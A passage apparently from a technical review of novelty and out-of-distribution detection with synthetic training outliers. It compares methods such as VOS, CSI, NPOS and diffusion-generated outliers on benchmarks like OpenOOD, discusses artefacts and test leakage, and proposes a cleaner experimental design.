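| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 64.6% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 61.8% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 46.6% | 99.9% |
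| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Tiny-ImageNet | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN scenes | 40.7% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Random noise | 10.2% | 14.1% |

The house-number classifier learned to reject every kind of novel input, including noise, but the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject almost nothing except house numbers. On Tiny-ImageNet and the scenes, the CIFAR-10 classifier did worse than with ordinary training, which was already worse than guessing.

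Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers didn't cover the other test outliers. This fits the likelihood-ratio argument. A photograph of a bedroom is much more like a CIFAR-10 photograph than like a house number, so a network trained to separate the two will probably treat the bedroom as normal. For the house-number classifier, the same resemblance makes the bedroom an outlier. But that classifier's AUROC on noise also rose, from 72% to 100%, even though noise resembles neither photographs nor digits. Perhaps, with ten varied classes of outlier, the easiest solution for the network was to be confident only when it found a digit.

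Real outliers did worse than synthetic ones in one comparison. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with real images of house numbers as outliers caught only 10.5% of LSUN scenes while accepting 95% of normal images, compared with the 39.1% that Lee and colleagues reported for their generator.

Using training outliers of only one colour can have the same effect as a narrow choice of dataset. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits in seven colours and counted all red digits, and ones of any colour, as normal. A two-way classifier trained with only blue outliers had an AUROC of 75% on outliers of all colours. With handwritten letters in various colours as the training outliers, the AUROC was 98%.

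The 75% AUROC includes the blue outliers. If the classifier ranked those perfectly and all six outlying colours were equally common, its AUROC on the other five colours averaged 70%. Training on blue digits therefore helped a little with other colours, but far less than one would want, since the detector only has to distinguish red digits from those of any other colour.

To see what the detector had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to change an outlier as little as possible until the detector scored it as normal. With the detector trained on letters, the generator correctly turned outlying digits red or reshaped them into ones. With the detector trained on blue digits, this roughly worked for a blue zero, but the altered versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight did not look normal. If a detector already scores a yellow eight as normal, the generator can leave it almost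 unchanged.

The same paper also reports a strong result in favour of transfer. Liznerski and colleagues treated a few types of German traffic sign, such as speed limits, as normal and used the remaining signs as test outliers. The training outliers were photographs of animals, plants and household objects from CIFAR-100, which has no class of traffic signs. A two-way classifier could have separated its training sets by accepting anything that looked like a sign, yet it reached an average AUROC of 94.3% over ten choices of normal signs. A one-class method related to Deep SVDD reached 93.0% with the same outliers, while Deep SVDD itself, which uses no outliers, reached 58.2%.

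Some of the test signs probably differed from the normal ones in colour or shape, so the shift wasn't always a near one. Still, a warning triangle has little in common with a photograph of a beaver. As with the house numbers, the training outliers were varied, and the simplest way to reject them all may have been to check for the ring and disc of a speed limit sign.

### A few scattered outliers added to known ones

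Lau and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety on tabular data, using one known type of outlier and uniform synthetic ones. In their network-traffic data, the type marked as known in the results is privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains rights that an ordinary user lacks. The other three attack types appeared only in the test data. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score the proportion of outliers in the test data.

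| Synthetic outliers per real training example | Denial of service | Probing | Remote access | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 1 per 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| Guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |

Without synthetic outliers, the network did worse than guessing on two of the unknown attacks. Adding one scattered synthetic point per thousand real examples corrected most of this, and adding a thousand times as many helped little more. So few points can't fill a high-dimensional space, which means the network must have extrapolated from them. The synthetic points also lowered the network's score on the known attack.

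Across five datasets, synthetic outliers improved this plain classifier on 19 of 24 unknown categories. Results for other detectors varied. Deep SAD, the one-class method that lost its ability to flag boots after training on shirts, improved on only 9 of the 24. In one unknown category of harmful text, a close variant of the plain classifier scored 0.08 with or without synthetic outliers, below the roughly 0.13 expected from guessing.

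### From one synthesis family to another

If a detector learns to recognise only the kind of outliers its training method produces, it should do poorly on outliers made by a different method. Mirzae and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training on images from their early-stopped diffusion model and testing on images from StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN, and on real photographs from the nearest CIFAR-100 class. The normal data were again a single CIFAR-10 class. In the table, "nearest neighbours" is a distance score on a pretrained network without further training, and OpenGAN trains on images from its own GAN.

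| Detector | Diffusion images | StyleGAN-ADA images | Nearest CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 61.7% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| OpenGAN, one-class version | 58.1% | 64.4% | 50.0% |
| Transformaly | 75.0% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| Trained on diffusion images | 96.4% | 95.1% | 90.0% |

The detector's AUROC was only 1.3 points lower on the GAN's images than on its own generator's images. On the GAN images, it beat Transformaly by 13 points.

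This result alone doesn't show that the detector learned what normal images look like. Many of the GAN's images are distorted, and the two generators may leave similar traces in their images. A detector that recognised these traces would score well on images from both generators, even images that are normal in every relevant way. The real photographs are better evidence because no generator made them, and training on diffusion images helped with those too.

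OpenGAN shows that training on generated images isn't enough to detect other kinds of novelty. Training on its own GAN's images did not enable the detector to recognize another GAN's images, and it did no better than guessing on real photographs.

Training with rotated images also improves detection of another kind of novelty, though the gain is smaller. The labelled version of CSI, a contrastive method that uses rotated copies, had an AUROC of 78.5% on blends of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.7% for labelled contrastive learning without the rotations. A stricter test would train on outliers from all but one of several recipes, test on the recipe left out, and repeat this for each recipe. Unlike a test with a single training recipe, it could show whether a variety of recipes helps.

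### From synthetic outliers to real ones

The labelled comparison in CSI also covers real objects. Tack and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 ImageNet classes, with and without rotated copies of the images. They scored upright test images by maximum softmax probability, which does not involve rotation.

| Test outliers | Contrastive learning | With rotated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.3% | 93.4% |
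| Dogs | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Pets | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Flowers | 92.2% | 96.0% |
| Food | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| Scenes | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Assorted objects | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Textures | 92.1% | 93.7% |

AUROC rose for all eight sets. This is good evidence of transfer, because images such as birds are not rotated versions of anything in the training set. However, the gains are small for some sets and come from a single training run. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, AUROC rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 97.3% to 96.5% on house numbers.

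Generated images have had more extreme effects. Mirzae and colleagues changed only the model that generated the training outliers, keeping the same pretrained network, training loss and nearest-neighbour score. All the test outliers were real photographs. BigGAN and the two StyleGANs are larger GANs, and DenseFlow builds images through a chain of reversible steps.

| Source of training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Weather | Blood cells | Factory defects |
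|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| Variational autoencoder | 93.8% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 68.8% |
| Simple GAN | 94.5% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 71.8% |
| BigGAN | 96.9% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 76.4% |
| StyleGAN-ADA | 97.8% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 96.5% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.2% |
| DenseFlow | 96.4% | 84.9% | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| Diffusion, stopped early | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

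Every generator helped on CIFAR-10, but only the diffusion model helped on weather and factory defects. The autoencoder's images did the most harm, lowering AUROC on weather by 17 points.

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, so the network may have learned to represent sharpness and lost some of the features that separate rain from sunshine. Mirzae and colleagues blame artefacts and a lack of variety. But a lack of variety can't fully explain the lower scores. Of the generators that lowered the score on weather, BigGAN lowered it least, even though its images covered a smaller share of the real ones (44%) than any other generator's.

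### When the recipe doesn't suit the data

A recipe can work well for one kind of novelty and badly for another. Karzanov and Detyniecki compared several recipes in 2026 on four datasets, all meant to test near shift:

- The dog classifier meets breeds that resemble the ones it knows.
- The product classifier learns from flawless items in MVTec, the set of factory photographs, and meets defective ones.
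- The digit classifier learns each digit in a fixed colour and meets the same digits in the wrong colours.
- The retina classifier grades damage from diabetes and meets other eye diseases.

The table gives AUROC with the energy score.

| Training outliers | Dogs | Defects | Coloured digits | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 94.9% | 85.6% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 99.3% | 80.4% | 94.7% | 70.5% |
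| Dream-OOD | 79.0% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 73.4% |
| NCIS | 99.4% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.5% | 79.2% |

VOS, which samples outliers from the tail of a Gaussian, was nearly perfect on dog breeds but lowered AUROC on defects by more than 14 points. The detector accepted 71% of defective products, up from 28%. Averaged over the four datasets, VOS still looks slightly helpful, at 86.2% compared with 84.6% without outliers. Dream-OOD, which generates photographs, hardly affected results on defects but lowered AUROC on dogs by 9 points.

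VOS did poorly on defects, probably because a scratched bottle is still a bottle. VOS trains the network to give real bottles low energy and synthetic outliers high energy, and a scratch may not move the features towards those outliers. GCOS, from the same paper, finds directions in which normal images hardly vary, and scratches may be more visible there. GCOS and NCIS both improved detection on all four datasets, although Karzanov and Detyniecki tuned the diffusion-based methods separately for each dataset.

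The test sets may be small. Every FPR95 for the five dog classifiers in the table is a multiple of 5%, which suggests there were only 20 outlying dogs, or slightly more. The drop on defects is still large enough to take seriously, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between methods is not meaningful here.

Rotation has a more obvious limit, since it needs normal images to have a right way up. This explains why it fails on textures, and Tack and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to predict rotation had an AUROC of 94.3% with cars as the normal class but 78.3% with aeroplanes, its worst result for any of the ten classes. Two older detectors that don't use rotation did better on aeroplanes than on cars. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, scored 40.9% on cars and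 65.6% on aeroplanes, and a GAN-based detector scored 53.1% and 75.7%.

In photographs, cars nearly always stand on their wheels, but an aeroplane may be climbing, banking or flying overhead, so turning its picture sideways doesn't make it look very unusual. The older detectors may also benefit from the plain blue sky behind most aeroplanes, so the comparison doesn't prove that orientation is the cause. CSI narrowed the gap but did not close it, with 99.1% on cars and 89.9% on aeroplanes.

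### Recipes written for a particular detector

Another way to choose a recipe is to start from the detector's weaknesses. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as an Algorithmist*, asked a language model to do this for tables of data such as medical measurements. Their method, LLM-DAS, gives the model a description of a detector but no data, and the model writes a program that makes outliers the detector would probably miss.

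One of the detectors is the isolation forest, which cuts the data at random values until each point is alone and gives a high novelty score to points that need few cuts. The program for this detector starts from the normal points with the highest novelty scores and moves them into emptier regions while trying not to reduce the number of cuts needed to isolate them. A second classifier then learns to separate the normal data from the resulting outliers, and LLM-DAS adds this classifier's score to the isolation forest's.

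Ye and colleagues applied this to five detectors and tested them on real outliers from 36 datasets. Each detector's average AUROC rose by 2.7 to 4.4 points. The synthetic outliers improved each detector on 21 to 28 of the datasets and brought no gain on the rest.

Ye and colleagues also gave one detector, the one-class support vector machine, outliers meant for other detectors. Across seven datasets, its area under the precision–recall curve rose by an average of 0.030 with outliers from the program written for it and by 0.008 with outliers from the isolation forest's program. It fell by 0.021 with outliers from a program written for PCA, a detector that flags points lying far from the main directions of variation. They conclude that matching the outliers to the detector is the critical factor.

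The results for single datasets suggest that the data matter at least as much:

| Change in area under the curve | Own program | PCA's program |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | +0.122 | −0.004 |
| Glass | +0.111 | +0.111 |
| Imgseg | +0.071 | +0.038 |
| Shuttle | +0.042 | +0.046 |
| Speech | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| Cardio | −0.053 | −0.148 |
| Vowels | −0.087 | −0.190 |

Both programs helped on Glass and Shuttle, and both did harm on Cardio and Vowels. Vertebral was the only dataset where one program gave a clear gain and the other did not. A program that exploits a detector's weak points can still produce outliers that differ from the real ones in a dataset. Without real outliers to test on, a user couldn't know in advance whether the synthetic ones would help, as on Glass, or do harm, as on Vowels.

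### Overlap between training and test outliers

The simplest explanation for successful transfer is that the training and test outliers were fairly similar. This accounts well for the failures, since house numbers don't resemble bedrooms and blue digits share only their shapes with yellow ones. It also accounts for some successes, such as the house-number classifier that trained on photographs and then rejected other photographs.

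The traffic signs are harder to explain this way, and so are the birds that CSI detected after training on rotated copies. In the network-traffic experiment, uniform outliers can fall anywhere, so in principle they overlap with every kind of attack. But one outlier per thousand examples leaves almost all of the space empty, and the detector still did nearly as well as it did with a thousand times as many.

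However, the test outliers could still overlap with the training outliers in ways that are hard to see. Images that look different to a person may have similar features, and a test outlier may only need to lie on the same side of the normal data as the training outliers to be detected. Researchers could check this by measuring how far each test outlier is from the training outliers in feature space and seeing whether the gains shrink with distance. The map of CutPaste's features is a partial check, and it showed real defects lying apart from the pasted patches. This counts against the strict explanation that a detector recognises only what its recipe can produce.

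### Better features or a good starting network

In Mirzae and colleagues' method, synthetic outliers affect detection only through the features, so they must improve the features in some sense, as many researchers who make such outliers expect. But the features were better for a particular purpose. The same training with an autoencoder's images made them worse for detecting unfamiliar weather, and five of the other generators had much the same effect.

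Features that improve novelty detection also do not necessarily help with other tasks. Using rotated copies barely changed the accuracy of a simple classifier on the features that Tack and colleagues' method learned without labels. In the labelled version, rotated copies raised accuracy from 93.8% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 percentage points on the 30 ImageNet classes. Accuracy would probably have risen more if the network had learned a generally richer description of animals and vehicles.

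The gains may also come from pretraining. A network pretrained on millions of photographs may already be able to separate cats from tigers, and training on almost any outliers might bring out that ability. Mirzae and colleagues repeated the near-shift test with five pretrained networks, so we can compare each network's AUROC before and after training on the diffusion images. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

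| Pretrained network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5% | 81.1% | 9.6 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 12.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.5% | 90.0% | 24.5 points |
| ResNet-152 | 58.5% | 74.7% | 16.2 points |
| ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 | 50.0% | 85.9% | 35.9 points |

All five networks improved, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular choice of network. Their initial ranking didn't predict their final ranking. ConvNeXt-B started first and finished third, while the network that started at chance level finished second. That network may already have had features that the nearest-neighbour score failed to use.

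The two networks with the largest gains had been trained only on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 had been trained further on the usual 1,000 classes, which may have removed distinctions that the diffusion images could otherwise have brought out. This is only a guess, because there are so few networks and they also differ in design. Like CLIP, these networks had probably seen many of the "novel" animals during pretraining.

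Pretraining can't explain why one generator's images raised AUROC on weather to 97.0% and another's lowered it to 69.6%, since both experiments started from the same network. It also can't explain the gains from rotated copies, because Tack and colleagues trained their networks from random weights. The effect of diffusion images without pretraining is harder to judge, because all five networks in the table were pretrained.

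## What scores on near-shift benchmarks show

A network trained on synthetic outliers may score better on near-shift benchmarks for either of two reasons. It may have learned what normal data look like, in which case the gain should extend to novelty that nobody foresaw. Or it may only have learned to reject its synthetic outliers, which the test outliers happen to resemble. Researchers disagree about whether benchmark scores can show which explanation is right. The question arises only if there is a gain, and checking that requires testing every method on the same images.

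### One protocol for forty methods

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran about 40 methods under one protocol in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They had looked at the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice. The accompanying public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), gives this inconsistency as the reason it was still unclear which methods work.

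For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny-ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes that overlap with the known classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 among the near outliers. A third benchmark uses 200 ImageNet classes as training data. Its near outliers are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 categories in the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures selected by hand.

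The meaning of "near" varies somewhat between these benchmarks. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues judged nearness by what the pictures show. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they counted a test set as near if the detectors of 2023 did badly on it, whatever the reason. Outliers with content close to the training data can still be easier to detect than far ones. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score of an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far one.

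### Near and far results

The tables give AUROC from *OpenOOD v1.5*, with the standard deviation over three training runs. The first three rows are post-hoc scores on an ordinary classifier. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) and plain outlier exposure also use real outside images. The first table covers near shift.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.0 ± 0.3% | 80.3 ± 0.1% | 83.3 ± 0.1% |
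| Energy score | 87.6 ± 0.5% | 80.9 ± 0.1% | 82.5 ± 0.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 ± 0.2% | 80.2 ± 0.2% | 81.6 ± 0.2% |
| VOS | 87.7 ± 0.5% | 80.9 ± 0.3% | 82.5 ± 0.1% |
| NPOS | 89.8 ± 0.3% | 78.4 ± 0.4% | 79.4 ± 0.4% |
| CSI | 89.5 ± 0.2% | 71.5 ± 0.3% | not run |
| MixOE | 88.7 ± 0.8% | 81.0 ± 0.2% | 82.6 ± 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 ± 0.2% | 88.3 ± 0.1% | 84.8 ± 0.2% |

The second is for far shift.

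| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 90.7 ± 0.4% | 77.8 ± 0.4% | 90.1 ± 0.1% |
| Energy score | 91.2 ± 0.9% | 79.8 ± 0.6% | 90.9 ± 0.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 ± 0.1% | 82.4 ± 0.2% | 93.2 ± 0.2% |
| VOS | 90.8 ± 0.9% | 81.3 ± 0.1% | 91.0 ± 0.3% |
| NPOS | 94.1 ± 0.5% | 82.3 ± 1.6% | 94.5 ± 0.1% |
| CSI | 92.0 ± 0.3% | 66.3 ± 1.2% | not run |
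| MixOE | 91.9 ± 0.7% | 76.4 ± 1.4% | 88.3 ± 0.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0 ± 0.1% | 81.4 ± 1.5% | 89.0 ± 0.2% |

VOS trains a network to separate normal features from Gaussian tail samples by their energy, so its natural baseline is the energy score on an ordinary classifier. On near shift, VOS beat this baseline by 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01 points on the three datasets, far too little to distinguish from chance. On far shift, it gained 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and showed no clear gain on the other two.

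NPOS places its outliers just beyond the edge of the data. Compared with the nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary classifier, it did worse on near shift and mostly better on far shift. Its near-shift AUROC was 0.9 to 2.2 points lower across the three datasets. Its far-shift AUROC was more than a point higher on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where it had the best result in the table. Part of the near-shift drop may come from NPOS's training loss, which makes each class compact, rather than from its outliers. CIDER also makes each class compact but uses no outliers. Its near-shift AUROC was 73.1% on CIFAR-100, 5 points below NPOS, but about a point above NPOS on the other two datasets.

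None of VOS, NPOS, CSI and MixOE beat the best post-hoc score for near shift on any dataset, though MixOE came within 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. That comparison is a little unfair to the four methods, because it uses the best of 20 post-hoc scores, chosen after the fact. Three of the four beat the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10, two did on CIFAR-100, and none did on ImageNet.

CSI's collapse on CIFAR-100 is probably weak evidence about whether rotated images work as outliers. Its network classified only 61.6% of the known CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training, so something else had gone wrong. A simpler method, which adds a rotation-prediction task to an ordinary classifier, preserved the classifier's accuracy. Its near-shift AUROC of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 was the best of any method that uses no outside images, but on CIFAR-100 it reached 76.4%, about 4 points below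 the softmax score.

Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to run VOS, NPOS or CSI on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their best near-shift result on those classes, 82.2%, came from combining AugMix with ASH. AugMix blends distorted versions of a training image and keeps the original label, while ASH is a post-hoc method that removes most of the values in a late layer. ASH with ordinary training reached 78.2%, so training the network to treat distorted images as normal added 4 points. CSI instead trains a network to separate its altered images from the originals.

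### A large gain from outliers that resemble the test

Plain outlier exposure is the only method in the table that clearly succeeds on near shift. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 8 points higher than the softmax score's, and the two explanations differ on what such a gain means.

Its training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues made sure that none of these classes occurs in the test sets. But one of the two near test sets, Tiny-ImageNet, has 200 other ImageNet classes, and they attribute the gain to the resemblance between these and the training classes. They conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test outliers are similar to them. If the score on CIFAR-10, the other near test set, didn't improve at all, an average gain of 8 points would mean a gain of 16 points on Tiny-ImageNet, from around 80% to nearly perfect.

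The far-shift results fit this reading. With 200 ImageNet classes as training data and the other 800 as outliers, near-shift AUROC rose by 1.5 points while far-shift AUROC fell by 1.1.

MixOE's benchmark results are harder to reconcile with those in its original paper. In the paper's tests on unseen birds and cars, plain outlier exposure slightly harmed near-shift detection, and mixing the outliers with training images repaired the damage. Under the OpenOOD protocol, plain outlier exposure beat MixOE on near shift by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. The ranking may depend on how similar the training outliers are to the test outliers, with mixing helping when they differ and hurting when they are already close.

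### Outliers near the data, tests far from it

Zhang and colleagues point out that most test sets in the literature belong to the far group. This is also true for methods meant to produce outliers near the boundary. The headline result for BOOD, which pushes image features just across a class boundary, comes from tests on house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes. HamOS, which samples between neighbouring classes, is tested on digits, house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes. SynOOD, which repaints training photographs, is tested on plants, textures and two sets of scenes. MixOE, GCOS and the early-stopped diffusion model are exceptions because their main tests use similar classes.

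A far-shift benchmark fairly tests the claim that a thin layer of outliers protects against everything beyond it, but it doesn't show whether the detector notices a near shift, such as a new breed of dog. Zhang and colleagues also found that near-shift detection had improved more slowly than far-shift detection on ImageNet, and they suspect this is partly because of the kind of shift researchers had been designing for.

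Two of these later methods have near-shift results. Li and Zhang tested HamOS on OpenOOD's near groups. It beat every competing method on CIFAR-10, but no method was clearly ahead on CIFAR-100.

The HamOS paper gives standard deviations for its far-shift results. It reports that HamOS improves FPR95 over the next-best method by 27% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100. These are relative changes, equivalent to drops of 3.9 and 3.0 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 gain is very probably real, because it is more than four times the standard deviation between runs, which was under 1 point for both methods. The CIFAR-100 gain is less certain, at about twice the standard deviation of HamOS (1.4 points) and less than twice that of the next-best method (1.8 points).

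The CIFAR-100 average also includes outlier datasets on which HamOS did worse than another method. On handwritten digits, HamOS accepted 60.7% of outliers, while the nearest-neighbour score on the original network accepted 50.6%. On LSUN scenes, HamOS accepted 39.9% and VOS accepted 32.5%. These figures don't belong in the tables above because Li and Zhang fine-tuned a larger pretrained network and added LSUN to the far group.

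SynOOD improved near-shift AUROC by about 2 points over NegLabel, the detector it builds on. Li and colleagues report a similar gain on far shift, from 94.3% to 96.2%. They give no measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear how reliable these gains are. AugMix with ASH beat SynOOD by more than 4 points on near shift and nearly matched it on far shift (96.1%).

Even that comparison isn't quite like for like, because Li and colleagues added a third near test set, ImageNet-O, made up of pictures chosen because they fool the softmax score of one particular network. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because of how the pictures were chosen.

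### Traces of resizing

A detector can score well by picking up artefacts from how the test images were prepared. For years, a standard test for CIFAR classifiers used LSUN scenes and ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size, which left visible artefacts. When Tack and colleagues resized the images properly in 2020, CSI's AUROC on LSUN fell from 97.5% to 90.3%. The detector and the type of scene were the same, but it now misranked nearly 10 in 100 pairs of CIFAR and LSUN images, up from 2.5.

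OpenOOD excludes the faulty versions. Each of its near groups also contains one dataset from the same source as the training data. For instance, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so they should differ mostly in what the pictures show. Tiny-ImageNet comes from a different source and may still carry traces of it.

Synthetic outliers make this problem worse, because the training outliers have traces too. In the NCIS experiments, the method used to shrink the generated images mattered more than the method used to choose them. If a test set shares a trace with the training outliers, the score rises even though the network has learned nothing about new objects.

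One way to check for this is to vary the normal images. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ImageNet pictures to the normal test data, along with drawings and other renditions of the same classes, and newly collected photographs. These images still show the normal classes, so the detector should accept them. On near shift, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most methods lost more than 10 points. Detectors had been treating unfamiliar image conditions as a sign of novelty. Some of the drop is understandable because the classifier also recognised fewer of these images, but a factory that changed its lighting would still get many false alarms.

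### Settings chosen with real outliers

Many methods have settings that cannot be chosen from normal data alone, and researchers have often used outliers to choose them. OpenGAN, which uses its GAN's discriminator as the detector, relies on real outliers to decide when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that leak information from the test outliers.

When OpenGAN's validation outliers came from classes outside the test instead, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 53.7% on near shift and 54.6% on far shift, hardly better than guessing. The standard deviations between runs were 8 and 16 points. The softmax score of the underlying classifier reached 88.0% and 90.7%. The change of validation set may not be the only cause, because the rest of the set-up also differed from the original. Still, when results vary this much between runs, it is easy to choose a version that scored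 well by chance.

When Karzanov and Detyniecki compared GCOS with Dream-OOD and NCIS, they tuned the diffusion-based methods separately for each dataset. If anything, this favours GCOS's competitors, but it also means those methods' scores only show how well they perform after someone has found good settings for each dataset.

OpenOOD's protocol also takes its validation outliers from the same source as some of its test outliers. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the validation outliers are 1,000 pictures from 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, and pictures from other Tiny-ImageNet classes make up half of the near test. Zhang and colleagues use the validation pictures to choose the settings of post-hoc scores and to pick the best version of a network during training. This is far better than tuning on the test itself, and it treats all methods alike, but it assumes that the user has a sample of the right kind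 of outlier, which is impossible when the novelty is unforeseen.

### Networks that have seen the test classes

A test outlier may be new to the detector's training set but not to the pretrained network the detector uses. All 980 categories in SSB-hard come from the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. The networks that gained most from early-stopped diffusion images were pretrained on that collection, so their training probably included labelled pictures of almost every "novel" category in the test.

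NegLabel takes its "negative labels" from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning that also supplied ImageNet's categories. The list of labels may therefore include the name of a test outlier, and SynOOD uses the same list. An AUROC obtained this way shows that CLIP can match a picture to a word it has already been given, which is useful in practice but doesn't show that it can detect something unforeseen.

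Image generators bring in prior knowledge through the training outliers they produce. SyncOOD, a method that generates outliers for object detectors, removes concepts that overlap with the test so that the detector doesn't train on pictures of the test objects. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared categories with the test outliers, which, as Zhang and colleagues admit, turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. But a generator retains what it learned about a concept even when that concept is removed from the list of things to generate. A model trained on five billion captioned pictures has learned what a wheelbarrow looks like, and it may use that information when it generates a handcart.

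Prior exposure does not guarantee success, though. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, without any training on the task, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design. CLIP did much better on far shift, but the near-shift results were mixed, and the researchers drew no conclusion from them. They thought better scoring methods for CLIP might change this, and NegLabel is one such method.

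### The same few pairs of datasets

Researchers have tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers and LSUN scenes since at least 2017. A field can adapt to a test set even if nobody tunes on it, because researchers publish and copy the methods that do well and abandon the rest.

ASH shows how narrow a good result can be. It was the best post-hoc method on both near and far shift when tested with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one type of network. On CIFAR-10, its near-shift AUROC was 75.3%, 13 points lower than the softmax score's, and on ImageNet it did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with a transformer. They found no method that was best in every setting.

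Chance also affects the rankings. Suppose 40 methods are equally good and their AUROC varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. An average over three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the best of the 40 will on average score about 0.4 points above its true value. Leads of that size at the top of a table therefore mean little. A larger problem is that every run uses the same test pictures. More runs against CIFAR-100 would give a more precise estimate of how well a detector rejects CIFAR-100, but would not show how well it rejects other pictures.

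### A test that would separate the two explanations

An experiment could tell the two explanations apart by choosing the training outliers, the test outliers and the settings independently of one another.

1. Choose the network and every setting with normal data only, including how far the outliers lie from the data, their weight in the loss, the length of training and the novelty score. Record these choices before anyone looks at an outlier.
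2. Train one detector on each synthesis family, for example feature vectors from a Gaussian tail, rotated copies, mixtures of training images and generated photographs.
3. Train a control from the same starting weights, for the same number of steps and with the same loss on normal data, but without outliers. Use the same novelty score.
4. Test every detector on every family that produces images, and on natural novelty that people collect after step 1.

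Tail samples can serve only for training, because a vector from one network's feature space means nothing to another network. For a detector trained on family i and tested on outliers of kind j, the quantity of interest is

Δ(i, j) = AUROC with outliers from i − AUROC of the control,

with both measured on j. If a detector learns only its own negatives, Δ(i, i) will be large. Δ(i, j) will be close to zero or negative unless j resembles i, and it should shrink as the distance between i and j grows. If the outliers teach the network what is normal, Δ(i, j) should be positive for most kinds j, including distant ones. The distances should come from the control's features, since training on outliers moves the features of the other detectors.

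The natural novelty matters most, because two synthetic families can share traces that no real object has. New car models would work well. If a car went on sale after the pretraining data ended, neither CLIP nor an image generator can have been trained on photographs of the finished car. The researchers would also need new photographs of the known models, taken with the same cameras in the same places. Otherwise the detector could succeed by telling new photographs from old ones.

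A second control with clearly uninformative outliers would be useful. In the VOS experiments, Gaussian noise in feature space gave nearly half of the full method's gain, so some of Δ may come from training on outliers of any kind.

The number of runs needed to detect a gain depends on its size. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between two averages over three runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gain of half a point would be indistinguishable from noise. With ten runs each, the standard error is about 0.2, and a gain of that size would be just detectable. Detecting most of the near-shift differences between VOS and the energy score would take thousands of runs.

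However, more runs and more photographs can't replace more kinds of novelty. Ten thousand photographs of one new car model provide only one observation of whether the training carries over to an unforeseen model. An experiment with 30 new car models and 50 photographs of each would be smaller but provide much more evidence, provided that it reports Δ for every model, including those on which the detector got worse.
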